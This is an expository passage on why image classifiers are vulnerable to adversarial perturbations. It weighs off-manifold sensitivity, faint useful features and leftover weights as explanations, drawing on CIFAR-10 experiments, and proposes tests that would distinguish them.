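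One experiment used random noise to measure how strongly ResNet-18 networks respond to changes tangent and perpendicular to the data manifold. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods, and an autoencoder supplied the approximate tangent directions. Networks with little or no robust training responded more strongly to perpendicular noise than to tangent noise.

As robust training was made stronger, the response to perpendicular noise fell first, while the response to tangent noise barely changed. Beyond a certain strength, the tangent response fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. All the methods produced this pattern, although none of them distinguishes between the two kinds of direction. The pattern is also consistent with earlier measurements, in which adversarial training affected r_unc much more than r_in.

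When plotted as an image, a robust network's gradient often outlines the object, while an ordinary classifier's looks like noise. This may be because robust networks respond less to off-manifold directions. Srinivas and colleagues compared classifiers' gradients with the directions in which a diffusion model would change an image to make it more probable. The two matched best at intermediate strengths of robust training, when the networks had lost much of their off-manifold response but were still accurate.

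They also tested networks on pictures of handwritten digits with an irrelevant letter "A" added to each. An ordinary network was already less affected by noise on the letter than by noise on the digit, and robust training increased this difference considerably. Robust training therefore seems to reduce responses to irrelevant parts of the data as well.

These findings suggest that the off-manifold directions classifiers respond to are useless rather than useful, but they are not decisive. An autoencoder loses fine detail, so some of the noise counted as perpendicular may lie along faint useful features. Tests with random noise also measure the average response, not the worst case. Finally, the most robust CIFAR-10 models remain less accurate than the best ordinary ones, as expected if some of the responses they lost were useful.

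Li and colleagues tested the off-manifold conjecture with generative classifiers, which learn a model of the images in each class and choose the class under which the input is most probable. Their output away from the data therefore depends on how well each class's model fits the input, and they should resist off-manifold changes if the models are accurate. They were more robust than ordinary classifiers on digits and on a two-class task with aeroplanes and frogs. But those that modelled the images directly were less than 50% accurate on the full ten-class CIFAR-10 task, so these results are weak evidence about photographs in general.

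### Do off-manifold perturbations transfer?

Adversarial examples made on one network often fool another. The explanations predict different patterns of transfer because two networks trained on the same data can learn the same faint features, but their random starting weights are independent.

Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, attribute the poor transfer of perturbations between networks to their off-manifold part. When they suppressed this part during an otherwise standard attack, the average success rate on 12 other ImageNet networks rose from 15.2% to 20.2%. This suggests the off-manifold part was more specific to the network used to craft the attack than the rest of the perturbation was.

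The evidence is indirect because their standard way of suppressing off-manifold changes is to resize the image, which removes fine detail whether or not real images contain it. Resizing can therefore also remove faint useful features. The 12 networks also had different designs, while Crawford and colleagues compared copies of the same design. If fine textures transfer well between copies but poorly between designs, both results would be consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' account.

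### Observations that would separate the explanations

Leftover weights and faint features lead to different predictions for several experiments:

| Experiment | If leftover weights cause the gap | If faint useful features cause the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Start training with smaller weights | r_unc rises | r_unc changes little |
| Use a generator that reproduces finer detail | Ratio stays high | Ratio falls |
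| Remove off-manifold detail from all images and retrain | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls |
| Test the shortest perturbations on copies with other starting weights | Most fail | Most succeed |
| Train a new network on relabelled adversarial examples | Accuracy is close to guessing | Accuracy is well above guessing |

The third experiment requires retraining because an existing network may do badly on smoothed images only because it wasn't trained on them. The fourth should use the shortest perturbation for each image, since a perturbation at a fixed limit may be much longer than r_unc.

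Incomplete training and faint features would produce most of the same results. To tell them apart, one could train for much longer or use a method that speeds up learning in low-variance directions. This should increase r_unc without reducing accuracy if training had stopped too early, but make little difference if the network already used the faint features as well as possible.

The dimension of a class region and the amount of superposition are harder to test, because both could be results of robustness as well as causes. A useful experiment would change one of them directly, without adversarial training, and then measure r_unc and r_in. Gorton and Lewis ran a version of this experiment in small networks, but not in image classifiers, by changing how often features occur together.

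One experiment could measure how much zero-variance and low-variance directions each contribute. It would keep only the 216 main directions of each CIFAR-10 image, so that the other 2,856 have exactly zero variance. One set of networks would train on these reduced images and another on the originals. Attacks on both sets would start from the same reduced images and measure r_unc and the shortest change within the 216 directions. The experiment needs no generator, because an attack can stay within a flat subspace by projecting each step onto it.

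The classifiers in the first set can't learn anything from the 2,856 missing directions, so any response to them must come from leftover weights, the network's design or some other accidental effect of training. If the second set has larger ratios, the difference comes from learning in low-variance directions. If the second set is also more accurate, at least some of what it learned from those directions is useful.
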